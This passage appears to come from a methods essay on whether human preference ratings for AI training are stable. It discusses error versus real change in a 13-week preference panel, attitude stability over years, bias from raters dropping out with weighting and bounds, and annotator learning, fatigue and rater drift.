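A result of 0.27 is therefore barely distinguishable from no trait. Harry and Feng (2026) later applied a correction to the same data in *Personas Are Not People* and got an average ICC of 0.013 for the five main personality traits.

Most of the variation is more likely to be measurement error than change in people's state, so it doesn't show that personality is 99% state. When both tools scored the same post on the same dimension, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. The author's mood can't explain that disagreement, because both scores came from a single post.

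Harry and colleagues argue against this because the ICC was nearly the same for all 26 dimensions, and they say noise would have made it vary. But with this many users, noise would put the ICC close to 0.25 for every dimension. Their better evidence is that scores differed between forums in sensible ways. Posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on achievement. So the data contain some real state, but the study can't show how much, and it gives no usable estimate of how stable raters' preferences are.

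### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured preference change more directly while building *HorizonBench*, a test of AI models with simulated users. They wanted the users' preferences to change at a realistic rate, so they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. The resulting public dataset has 83,024 ratings.

In every survey, participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spicy food, crowded places and the time of day they liked to do things. Others were closer to values, such as competition, following social norms, or making personal sacrifices to help others. Participants also forecast how they would rate each preference in later surveys.

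The part about life events worked like this:

1. Participants described something new that they planned to do in the next two weeks.
2. They listed six of their own preferences that it might affect, and rated them.
3. At the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened, was under way, or had been delayed, cancelled or postponed.
4. They rated the same six preferences again.

The dataset contains 960 of these reports. Participants also mentioned other important life events, and from the third survey on they could explain why a rating differed by at least two points from their forecast. Later surveys still included the preferences tied to earlier events, so that researchers could follow them for more than two weeks.

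The participants resemble professional raters more closely than most survey samples do. About 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Nearly all were under 40, and nearly all had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. All 160 completed every survey, so the dataset probably leaves out people who dropped out.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points in either direction. Of the 470 events that had complete ratings and had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

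Li and colleagues' three-point cut-off is strict, since a move that large takes someone from neutral to the end of the scale. The choice of cut-off greatly affects the share of events that qualify, which is 45.7% with a two-point cut-off and 6.6% with a four-point one. But large rating errors can still meet a strict cut-off, and with six ratings per event there are plenty of chances for two of them.

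### Could error alone produce the 17.5%?

Suppose no event changed anything, and each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving by three points or more through error. The chance that between two and five of the six would move is

$$1 - 0.87^6 - 6(0.13)(0.87^5) - 0.13^6 = 0.178$$

So 17.8% of events would appear to have changed people's preferences, slightly more than Li and colleagues found. By similar calculations, an error rate of about 25% would produce their result for the two-point cut-off, and about 7% would do so for the four-point cut-off.

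An error rate of 13% is plausible. Suppose participants' real ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and they answer roughly one rating in six at random. Around 30% of before-and-after pairs would then contain at least one random answer. The two ratings in such a pair would be at least three points apart about 41% of the time, so a little under 13% of all pairs would differ that much because of random answers. The surveys were long enough to make some random answers likely. In the first, participants had to give 52 current ratings and six forecasts for each, or 364 numbers, before the questions about the planned event.

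Under the simplest version of this explanation, where errors are independent and equally common for everyone, an event that meets the definition should have about 2.2 large moves on average. The actual average was 2.61, so large moves occurred together more often than expected. Real effects of events would produce this pattern, since a new job might change several preferences at once.

Differences in carefulness would also produce the published figures. Suppose careless participants reported 22% of events, and each rating of those events had a 35% chance of a large error, compared with 5% for the rest. Then 17.5% of events would qualify, with an average of 2.6 large moves, even though no preference had changed. Because these percentages were chosen to fit the published figures, they show only that error is a possible explanation. The confidence interval can't rule it out, because it covers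 uncertainty about which people took part, not the possibility that the measure counts error as change.

Researchers could use the dataset to settle the question, starting with the events that never took place. Participants chose six preferences for those events too, and rated them two weeks apart. If preferences also "changed" for about 17% of cancelled events, the real events probably did very little. If the figure were 5%, the real events would be the obvious explanation for most of the large changes that followed them. Li and colleagues left delayed, cancelled and postponed events out of their main estimate and report no separate rate for them alongside it. The estimate uses 470 of the 953 events with at least one usable rating, though some of the other 483 were missing ratings rather than cancelled.

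Cancelled events are an imperfect comparison. Someone may cancel a camping trip because they have lost interest in the outdoors. In that case, the change in preference caused the cancellation. Illness could make someone cancel a trip and also affect their mood when they fill in the survey. Delayed events may be somewhat better but have the same weakness.

Researchers could also use the 52 regular preferences for comparison, taking six unrelated to the planned event and counting how often two to five of them moved by three points over the same fortnight. This would hold the participant and their carefulness constant. However, people might rate familiar survey items more consistently than preferences they had just thought of themselves, so a difference between the two sets wouldn't necessarily come from the event.

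Participants kept rating the same six preferences, so perhaps the best comparison is between the fortnight of the event and later fortnights in which nothing similar happened. The later ratings also allow a three-wave test, which checks whether a change lasts. If a rating rises from 2 to 6 after the event and stays near 6 for the next two months, the preference has probably changed. If it is back at 2 a fortnight later, the 6 was either a mistake or a passing enthusiasm.

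Until someone runs these comparisons, 17.5% is best read as how often several ratings move a long way in two weeks, for any reason. The share of events that change preferences could be close to that figure or several times lower.

### Settled and changing attitudes over years

Thirteen weeks is also short for judging whether a change is lasting. Over longer periods, the best evidence is on social and political attitudes. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the GSS panels from 2006 to 2014 to compare two accounts of how people change. In the active updating model, person $i$'s answer at wave $t$, written $y_{it}$, starts from their last one:

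$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}$$

Here $\nu_{it}$ is whatever is new since last time, such as an argument, a friend's example or a piece of news. It becomes part of the person's starting point for every later answer. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline $U_i$, and whatever is new affects only the current answer:

$$y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}$$

Suppose someone disagrees in the first wave of a survey that working mothers can be as close to their children as other mothers, and agrees in the second. If people update their views in ways that can last, the best prediction for the third wave is the second answer, and the first adds nothing. If dispositions are settled, both answers are equally good evidence about a baseline that doesn't change, so the best prediction gives them equal weight.

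Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results varied, but overall they fitted settled dispositions better. Most of the change between waves did not persist, so it was either temporary or error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and it was more common for public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a political party, than for private attitudes.

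Someone can have a settled disposition and still give answers that vary widely around it. On some questions, people's answers looked close to random, as Converse's idea of non-attitudes would predict. But people were consistent on some obscure policy questions as well as on prominent ones, which suggests that they hold more real opinions than Converse thought.

If individuals seldom change their views permanently, a society's views must change mainly because its members are replaced. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the GSS dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey's findings support the view that shifts like this come largely from younger generations replacing older ones. Newcomers caused a similar but much faster shift among Bing Copilot's users.

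Preferences between AI responses may be less settled than attitudes to religion or abortion. People have had decades to form those attitudes, but most have used chatbots for only a few years. Kiley and Vaisey found that younger adults were still acquiring some of their lasting dispositions, and users of a new technology may be in a similar position. But a liking for brief or blunt answers may be part of a much older preference about how other people should talk. A three-wave panel with anchor items would be the natural way to find out.

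### Risk, patience and generosity

Economists care whether preferences are stable because their models often treat a person's willingness to take risks, wait for a reward or give to others as fixed. Li and colleagues describe two views of apparent changes in taste. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that tastes stay the same while people accumulate experience. In their view, someone who comes to enjoy opera has learned how to listen to it, but their underlying tastes haven't changed. Loewenstein and colleagues argued in 2003 that tastes do change and that people underestimate by how much, a tendency they called projection bias.

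Preferences about risk and time also change at very different speeds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on preference change, describes experiments in which hunger and arousal, both temporary states, altered people's impatience and their evaluation of risks. It also describes long-term studies in which people gained self-control and became more future-oriented over the course of adulthood. A single measurement of patience reflects both kinds of change, so a researcher who tested someone once when hungry and once after lunch could easily mistake the effect of hunger for long-term development.

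The HorizonBench panel could help to test these ideas because its 52 preferences include risk, planning and altruism. Li and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to test for projection bias. If people have this bias, their forecasts should vary less over time than the ratings they later give. Random error in the ratings would produce the same pattern. Someone whose attitude to risk never changes might sensibly forecast a 5 for every survey and then report 5, 4, 6 and 5. A fair test would need to subtract this error first, or check whether ratings move steadily in one direction while the forecasts stay the same.

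## What happens to the estimates when raters drop out?

Separating changes in preference from rating error takes repeated answers from the same people, and many of them don't come back. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) mentions an American election panel that interviewed people monthly and lost 36% of them in under a year, a loss survey researchers call attrition. If the people who leave would have reversed their answers as often as the people who stay, attrition only makes the estimate less precise. If not, the estimate is biased, and starting with more raters won't fix it.

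### Three assumptions about who leaves

Statisticians classify missing answers by what the missingness depends on, following a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976.

Answers are missing completely at random if dropout is unrelated to any answer, recorded or not. This would be true if a vendor could afford only half its raters in September and chose which ones to keep by lottery.

Answers lost to dropout are "missing at random" if dropout depends only on things the researchers recorded. For example, raters who contradicted themselves in the first session might be twice as likely to leave. The assumption still holds if, among raters with the same first-session record, those who left would have given similar answers in September to those who stayed. The term is misleading, because dropout in this example is far from random.

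Raters' missing answers are not missing at random if dropout still depends on those answers after accounting for the records. Suppose a rater who liked short responses in March comes to want detailed ones over the summer, gets tired of judging terse responses, and quits in August. The change in preference caused the dropout, and it happened after the rater's last recorded answer.

Analysts can't tell from a panel's data which of the last two describes it, because the answers they would need are missing. Si, Reiter and Hillygus (2015), in *Bayesian Latent Pattern Mixture Models for Handling Attrition in Panel Studies*, say that analysts therefore have to rely on strong assumptions that they generally can't verify. Many analysts drop everyone who missed a wave, which is safe only if the answers are missing completely at random. Others fill each gap with the person's previous answer, which is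 a terrible way to study reversals because it assumes that nobody who left had changed an answer.

### Weighting the raters who stay

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 raters to judge one item in March and again in September. They use repeated items in the first session to sort the raters into 500 steady and 500 unsteady ones. Steady raters reverse 5% of their answers, and 80% of these raters stay until September. Unsteady raters reverse 25% of their answers, and only 40% of these raters stay.

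| Raters | Started | Stayed | Reversals among stayers | Weight | Weighted number of raters | Weighted reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 500 | 400 | 20 | 1.25 | 500 | 25 |
| Unsteady | 500 | 200 | 50 | 2.5 | 500 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 70 | | 1,000 | 150 |

Of the 600 raters who stayed, 70 (11.7%) reversed their answer. If all 1,000 had stayed, 150 (15%) would have reversed theirs. The rate is lower among the stayers because two-thirds of them are steady, compared with half of the original group.

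Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each rater who stays as more than one person. Let $R_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ reverses and 0 otherwise, let $W_i$ be 1 if the rater stays and 0 otherwise, and let $p(x_i)$ be the probability that a rater with record $x_i$ stays. Here $x_i$ is either "steady" or "unsteady".

1. The researchers want the average of $R_i$ over all 1,000 raters, but they only see $R_i$ when $W_i = 1$.
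2. They divide each reversal they see by that rater's chance of staying, which gives $W_i R_i / p(x_i)$.
3. If staying depends only on the record, $W_i$ equals $p(x_i)$ on average, even among raters who reverse. The two cancel, and the average of $W_i R_i / p(x_i)$ is the average of $R_i$.

Step 3 is the missing-at-random assumption. Dividing by the total weight gives the estimate:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i W_i R_i / p(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i / p(x_i)} = \frac{20 \times 1.25 + 50 \times 2.5}{400 \times 1.25 + 200 \times 2.5} = \frac{150}{1000} = 15\%$$

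An unsteady rater who stays gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and so stands in for 1.5 others who left.

In practice, researchers estimate each rater's chance of staying, often with a logistic regression on what they recorded at the first wave. The estimate depends heavily on which variables they recorded. If the researchers had recorded only age, and both groups were the same age, everyone would get the same weight and the estimate would still be 11.7%. Deng and colleagues warn that demographic variables alone are unlikely to correct for attrition, yet survey organisations often build their weights from them.

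Weighting also reduces precision. The 600 weighted stayers give an estimate about as precise as 533 equally weighted ones would, which is a small loss. But if only 2% of the unsteady raters had stayed, ten people would each have a weight of 50, and one wrong click by one of them would move the estimate by five percentage points.

### When the reason for leaving goes unrecorded

Now suppose that raters who would change their answer are more likely to quit. Among these raters, 40% of the steady ones and 20% of the unsteady ones stay, which is half the average rate for each group. The others stay slightly more often than before, so 400 steady and 200 unsteady raters still remain.

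Of the 25 steady raters who would have reversed, 10 stay. Of the 125 unsteady ones, 25 stay. The weights haven't changed, since they depend only on how many people left each group. The weighted number of reversals is now

$$10 \times 1.25 + 25 \times 2.5 = 75$$

The estimate is 7.5%, half the true rate. The researchers followed the same procedure as before and cannot tell from the panel that it failed.

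This is a particular danger in studies of preference drift, because researchers who record a rater's consistency in March can't yet record that the rater will change their mind in July.

### Asking new people

A refreshment sample can recover some of the information the panel loses when raters drop out. It consists of new people, drawn at random from the original population, who answer the same questions as the panel at a later wave. Because they were never in the panel, dropout from it doesn't affect who is in the new sample.

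In a second example, 1,000 raters choose between a short response A and a long response B. Half choose A in March. By September, more of them prefer B, but only 40% of those who now prefer B are still rating, compared with 80% of those who now prefer A.

| March and September answers | Everyone | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| A, then B | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| B, then A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
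| B, then B | 450 | 180 | 270 |
| Share who reversed | 25% | 22.2% | 28.3% |

The researchers know everything in the "Stayed" column. They also know that, of the raters who left, 180 chose A in March and 280 chose B. Weighting by the March answer gives a reversal rate of 21.6%, which is slightly worse than not weighting. It also implies that 47% of the original raters would choose A in September.

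A large refreshment sample would put that figure at 35%. The 12-point gap shows that weighting by the March answer hasn't fixed the problem.

The new raters have no March answers, so they can't show directly how many people reversed, but they do narrow the range. If 350 of the original 1,000 raters would choose A in September, and 280 stayers did, then 70 leavers would have. At one extreme, all 70 had chosen A in March, and 110 leavers reversed. At the other, all 70 had chosen B, and 250 leavers reversed. Adding the 120 reversals among stayers gives 230 to 370 reversals, or 23% to 37% of the original raters.

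These bounds are the lowest and highest values that fit the data without any assumption about why people left. Without the refreshment sample, anywhere from none to all of the 460 raters who left could have reversed, and the bounds would be 12% and 58%. Including the new raters narrows the range by more than two-thirds and rules out both the unweighted and the weighted estimates.

The totals for each wave would alone allow anything from 15% to 85% here, but the stayers' answers are also known, and counting them narrows the range to 23–37%. In *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2026) expect bounds like these to be uninformative because, they say, any combination of answers with the right totals for each wave fits the data. That reasoning leaves out the stayers' answers. For a choice between two responses, bounds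 are worth calculating before making any assumption.

### From a range to a single estimate

To get a single figure, researchers have to assume something about dropout. Hirano and colleagues proposed the best-known assumption for panels with refreshment samples in 1998. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the rater chooses A in March and September, and 0 if they choose B. The additive non-ignorable model says that

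$$\log \frac{P(\text{stay})}{1 - P(\text{stay})} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 Y_1 + \alpha_2 Y_2$$

Whether a rater stays can depend on their March answer and on their September answer, which is unobserved for those who drop out. The coefficient $\alpha_2$ measures the dependence on the September answer. If $\alpha_2$ is zero, the missing answers are missing at random. Researchers don't need to assume in advance whether it is zero, because they can use the refreshment sample to estimate it.

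The model leaves out a term for the product $Y_1 Y_2$ because the data aren't enough to estimate one. There are eight unknown shares, one for each combination of March answer, September answer, and staying or leaving. The panel and the refreshment sample give seven independent constraints on these shares, and leaving out the product gives the eighth.

Deng and colleagues tested the model on simulated panels of 10,000 people with refreshment samples of 5,000. Among other quantities, they estimated how strongly a person's first answer predicted their second. The true value was 0.70. A model that assumed the answers were missing at random gave 0.84 on average, making people look more consistent than they were. The additive model gave 0.70.

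Franguridi and colleagues estimate a close relative of this model by raking, a method that dates from 1940. In their version, the chance of staying is a factor for the first answer multiplied by a factor for the second. For the raters choosing between A and B, raking works like this:

1. Start with the four counts for the stayers: 240, 80, 40 and 180.
2. Scale the two counts for people who chose A in March so that they add up to 500, and do the same for B.
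3. Scale the two counts for people who chose A in September so that they add up to 350, the number implied by the refreshment sample, and scale those for B to 650.
4. Step 3 has upset the March totals, so repeat steps 2 and 3 until the counts stop moving.

The estimated reversal rate is 22.0% after the first round, then 24.0%, 24.7% and 24.9%, on its way to the correct 25%.

Franguridi and colleagues make this work for continuous data, such as ratings from 0 to 100, and calculate the uncertainty of the result. In one simulation with about 30% dropout, the true covariance between the two waves was 0.40. Using only the stayers gave an estimate of about 0.29, while raking gave 0.38 with 1,000 people and almost exactly 0.40 with 5,000. Dropout in these simulations followed the additive assumption, so the results show that the method works when the assumption is true, but give no evidence that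 it is true of raters.

### When people leave because they changed

There is a good reason to doubt it. Whether a rater has reversed can be written as

$$\text{reversal} = Y_1 + Y_2 - 2 Y_1 Y_2$$

This contains the product term that the additive model leaves out. That model can represent a higher dropout rate among people who now prefer B, but not a higher rate among those who switched to B than among those who preferred B all along.

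Suppose that 80% of raters with unchanged preferences stay, but only 50% of those whose preferences reversed do. The true reversal rate is still 25%, but the rate among raters who stay is 17.2%, and raking raises it only to 20.1%. The final counts match the March totals and the refreshment sample exactly, so checking them against those figures doesn't reveal the error.

Deng and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated dropout with a product term and fitted the additive model, which omits that term. Their estimate of how strongly the first answer predicted the second was 0.99, but the true value was 0.70. When they included the product term and fixed it at its correct value, the estimate was 0.70 again.

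No one knows the correct value in a real study, so they recommend trying several. In the example, the estimate would be 20.1% if people who reversed were as likely to stay as the others, 22.1% if they were 80% as likely, and 25.0% if they were 62.5% as likely. A reader can then judge which assumption is believable. Si and colleagues offer a version of the model whose assumption is easier to think about. It assumes that, after allowing for a general difference in second answers between people who left and people who stayed, the first answer predicts the second equally well in both groups. For raters, this means that those who left have to be about as consistent as those who stayed, which is what is in doubt.

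Refreshment samples have weaknesses too. The new raters must come from the same population as the original ones, so later recruits from a different vendor don't qualify. Even properly recruited raters are new to the task, and if practice changes how people rate, their ratings will also differ from the panel's for that reason.

Race hardly changes between waves, so it can be used to check whether the refreshment sample matches the original panel. In the internet panel that Franguridi and colleagues use as an example, 21.5% of people dropped out between the first two waves. The share of white respondents was 14.4 percentage points lower in the refreshment sample than among the people who stayed, while dropouts and stayers differed by only about three points. Dropout can't explain the 14.4-point gap, so the two samples must have differed from the start. Franguridi and colleagues use sampling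 weights to adjust for such differences, and any correction for dropout depends on those weights being right.

### The direction of bias can be surprising

Deng and colleagues examined a panel on the 2008 American presidential election that had lost 37% of its members by October. At that point, 65% of the remaining members said they had given the candidates a lot of thought, compared with 72% of a refreshment sample. The additive model estimated the figure at 78% among those who had left. Politically interested people seemed to have been more likely to drop out, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite.

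One possible reason is that the organisers had offered larger payments to people who were slow to respond, who were mostly the less interested members. Another is that people who didn't care about politics declined to join a political survey a month before the election, in which case the refreshment sample was the biased one.

In a preference panel, a bonus for finishing might keep bored, careless raters, while raters with strong opinions might leave because they dislike the responses.

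### Three preference panels

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 of the 1,410 participants passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four, and 132 all five. The results cover only the 404, about a third of those who passed.

The study most plausibly underestimates how unstable people's preferences are, since participants who skim or answer at random seem more likely to fail a check or lose interest. But people with firm views may also have dropped out because making 60 comparisons every other day was tedious. On the least stable item, the 404 departed from their more common answer 20% of the time. Nobody can do so more than half the time, so the rate for all 1,227 could be anywhere from 7% to 40%, a range too wide to show whether the study's estimate is too low or too high.

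Keswani and colleagues could narrow this down with data they already have. Each session showed every anchor item twice, so even people who left after one session gave six pairs of answers. If those who left early contradicted themselves more often in the first session than those who stayed, weighting by those contradictions would correct part of the bias, though first-session answers can't show who changed their mind after leaving. They collected age, race and gender at the start, but asked about education, employment, religion and politics only at the end of the fifth session, so they can't use those answers for weighting because nobody who left early gave them.

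The HorizonBench panel, in which 17.5% of life events appeared to change people's preferences, is harder to correct for dropout. Li and colleagues released only the records of the 160 people who finished, so outsiders can't compare them with those who left or estimate anyone's chance of staying. They also released demographics only as totals, so outsiders can't reweight individuals by age or occupation.

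Dropout could have made the 17.5% estimate too low or too high. People whose lives had just been disrupted by a move, an illness or a new job may have been the least likely to finish a 13-week study. If so, the study missed some of the largest real changes, and the estimate is too low. Conscientious people are also more likely to finish long surveys, and they make fewer errors, which would lower the estimate further. But some people may have clicked through all seven surveys for the money, and their errors would look like change and raise the estimate.

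Weighting couldn't make these mostly young annotation and AI-training workers represent the public. It requires that every kind of person have some chance of being in the data, because a group with no members there can't be given a larger weight. For weighting to work even in a study of professional raters alone, those who finished would have to resemble those who dropped out.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports far less dropout in two randomised trials of how people respond to friendlier or more distant chatbots. In the first, people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% (1,820 of 2,028) reached the final session. In the second, people talked to a chatbot in a single session, and 86.5% of 1,506 came back for a follow-up about a month later. Before assigning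 anyone to a chatbot, the researchers excluded participants who failed attention or engagement checks, so those exclusions can't have made the groups differ.

Kirk and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups, and their results held up under inverse probability weighting. That is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. For example, the friendly chatbot might lose the 10% of its raters who found it cloying, and the distant one the 10% who found it cold. Average ratings would then be too high in both groups, so a decline in a chatbot's appeal would look smaller than it was and a rise would look bigger. The estimated difference between the chatbots could be too large or too small.

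Even 10% dropout leaves wide bounds on the average rating when the scale runs from 0 to 100. If the stayers average 60, the average for everyone is between 54 and 64. By the last week, people rated the friendly chatbot only about four points more engaging than the other, so bounds alone couldn't show which chatbot was ahead. But the bounds allow for extreme cases, such as every leaver giving a 0. Most leavers had already rated the chatbot several times, and those ratings make such cases very unlikely.

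### When the employer removes the rater

Commercial rating projects can also lose raters when an employer dismisses those who fail consistency checks. These dismissals select raters on the outcome that a study of reversals tries to measure.

Suppose the employer of the same 500 steady and 500 unsteady raters repeats ten items and dismisses anyone who reverses three or more. About 494 steady raters and 263 unsteady ones remain, and 8% of their repeated answers are reversals. That is below the original 15% partly because many unsteady raters have gone, and partly because some of those who remain happened to reverse fewer answers than they usually would. On ten new items, the same people would reverse about 12%.

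If an employer removes raters who reverse three of their answers on a test, the remaining records make human preferences look more stable than they are. Weighting those records by the inverse of each rater's chance of staying can't correct this, because raters with three reversals had no chance of staying. The employer has already seen their answers, so it can fix the problem by keeping the records of everyone who took the test, including those who failed.

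## Do raters' answers change because they learn the task?

By the second wave, the raters who remain in a panel are no longer beginners. Someone who has judged several hundred responses since March may choose differently in September because they want something different from an AI system, or because the work has changed how they answer. The work can do this in at least four ways:

| What happens | Effect on the answers | After a week off |
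|---|---|---|
| The rater gains skill | They notice things they used to miss, such as a skipped step | The change remains |
| The rater adopts shortcuts | They rely on one or two easy cues, such as length | The change mostly remains |
| The rater gets tired | They make more slips or keep giving the same answer | The change disappears |
| The rater forms an opinion because someone asked for one | Their answers become steadier, and they may want different things outside the study too | The change remains |

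When answering questions changes a person's opinions or behaviour, survey researchers call it panel conditioning.

In the rater's margin, skill and shortcuts are learning effects ($L$), and tiredness is part of the state ($S$). If a survey question leads a rater to form a lasting opinion, that change is preference drift ($D$), even though the survey caused it.

Telling these explanations apart would help a developer decide which labels to rely on. Later labels are better if raters are gaining skill, but earlier ones are better if raters are tiring or taking shortcuts. With panel conditioning, it is less obvious which to prefer, because most people who use an AI system have never rated anything and may not share opinions that raters formed on the job.

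### Gaining skill

The most direct way to look for learning is to give raters the same items before and after a long stretch of work. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, using 25 raters and a set of AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten of the raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each dialogue contained. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 new ones over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

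In the second round, raters kept about 65% of the labels they had given in the first. Random error could explain many of the changes, and the study has no measure of this error because nobody labelled the same dialogue twice within a round. But random error should move labels between two similar techniques about equally in both directions. The use of "Labeling" rose by 46% while "Liking" fell by 25%, and the most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". The raters seem to have learned to replace a vague category with a more specific one.

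It is harder to show that the new labels were better, since there was no answer key. Raters became more confident, and their average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. They also sped up while working through the new dialogues, so familiarity with the text is probably not the only reason. Agreement among the experts rose slightly in the second round, from 0.383 to 0.405 (1 is perfect agreement), but agreement among the other raters did not. Raters also reported about a fifth more workload and thought they had performed worse. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because learners become more aware of their mistakes, but fatigue might also explain it.

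They also used the two sets of labels to teach AI models the task. When one model saw 30 example dialogues with first-round labels, its answers had an average overlap of 0.521 with the raters' labels on the main set. With second-round labels, the overlap was 0.536. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the second-round labels were of higher quality. However, the raters had a question-and-answer session after the first round, before they labelled the second round and the main set. If the session changed how they applied the categories, the second-round labels would match the main set better even if they were no more accurate. The organisers avoided discussing any of the dialogues, which makes a large effect less likely.

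Raters in the study judged whether a dialogue fit a definition, which is closer to a question of fact than of preference. Raters can learn a definition, but they may have less to learn when choosing which AI response they prefer, though they can still get better at spotting a factual error or a missing step.

Raters also showed signs of panel conditioning, in which taking part in a study changes the participants. In interviews afterwards, raters described noticing manipulation in everyday conversation, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or peers. This was welcome in a project meant to help teenagers resist manipulation, but it would be a problem in a study of how people's preferences change by themselves.

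### Taking shortcuts and getting tired

Raters' answers can also get worse with experience. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students judge the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over the seven main batches, agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels also grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, rising consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that these two were labeling without paying close attention.

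That may be right, but even careful raters produce runs. In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If such tweets arrive in random order, the chance that two neighbours have the same label is

$$0.15^2 + 0.42^2 + 0.43^2 = 0.38$$

and the average run is $1/(1 - 0.38)$, or about 1.6 tweets. If a later batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, a careful rater's average run would be about 1.9. A change in the tweets can't be the whole explanation, because all three students saw the same ones and the third student's runs grew less consistently. But researchers should compare run lengths with what the mix of items would produce before they conclude that a rater has stopped thinking.

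Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. The students were probably just getting better at the task at that stage.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that raters who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. Or the students may sometimes have talked to each other. The software hid their labels from one another, but 901 tweets got all three labels within a minute, which suggests the students were working through the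 same list side by side. If they did confer, the early agreement was artificially high, and part of the later fall came from working apart.

The students also had exams. The fifth batch, where agreement fell most, coincided with the end of a university quarter, and the last batch ran until the day before a break in non-academic activities. The study can't separate the effects of rating 3,500 tweets from those of a busy term. No student labelled the same tweet twice. Like the dialogue study, it wasn't about preferences, since the students judged what a tweet expressed and not whether they liked it.

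Tasks with right answers make it easier to see individual raters tire. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred photographs and the second. If every worker had been 95% accurate throughout, chance would produce about one such decline, so most of the 18 declines are probably real. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs weren't the reason.

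The workers' accuracy declined in very different ways. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got sharply worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around photographs 100 to 120 and then recovered completely, which looks more like a lapse of attention than tiredness. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and then declined and partly recovered. Half of the 18 workers had passed the dataset's attention checks.

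Declines this large affected only 0.7% of workers, but the task was easy and short. Tiredness can build up over a working day. Mou and colleagues describe a study that compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior staff had reviewed. The drafts generally became less similar to the final versions as the day went on, with some recovery around lunchtime.

A preference rater who stopped paying attention after 120 items would be harder to detect, because their labels would still look like real preferences. Anchor items would help reveal this if they appeared both early and late in each session. Tired raters should reverse more answers late in the day and fewer the next morning.

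### Strict days and lenient days

Educational testers have worried about these changes for decades, because a student gets a lower score if their essay goes to a strict rater, or to an ordinary rater on a strict day. They use the term "rater drift" for a change in how a rater scores over time. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished between raters gradually moving away from shared criteria within a session and raters applying the criteria differently in different sessions.

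The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the joint result of the student, the question and the rater. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes versions in which the rater's severity can change. Leaving out a scaling constant, the chance that a student gets a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ follows

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_j - b_q - \beta_{it} - d_k$$

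where $\theta_j$ is the ability of student $j$, $b_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$, $\beta_{it}$ is the severity of rater $i$ in period $t$, and $d_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from $k-1$ to $k$. If a rater's severity rises by 0.5, the odds that an essay gets a 4 rather than a 3 fall by 39%.

Earlier models estimated each rater's severity separately for every period. Uto's model assumes instead that severity usually changes gradually:

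$$\beta_{it} \sim N(\beta_{i,t-1}, \sigma_i)$$

A rater's severity in each period comes from a normal distribution centred on their severity in the previous period, with a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that is small for steady raters and large for changeable ones. Linking the periods this way makes the estimates more accurate when a rater has scored only a few essays in a period.

The model can't distinguish a stricter rater from a weaker batch of essays without some safeguard, such as having several raters score the same essays or having the organisers distribute essays at random. It also can't show why a rater became stricter, because tiredness, practice and a real change in standards would all appear as a higher $\beta_{it}$.

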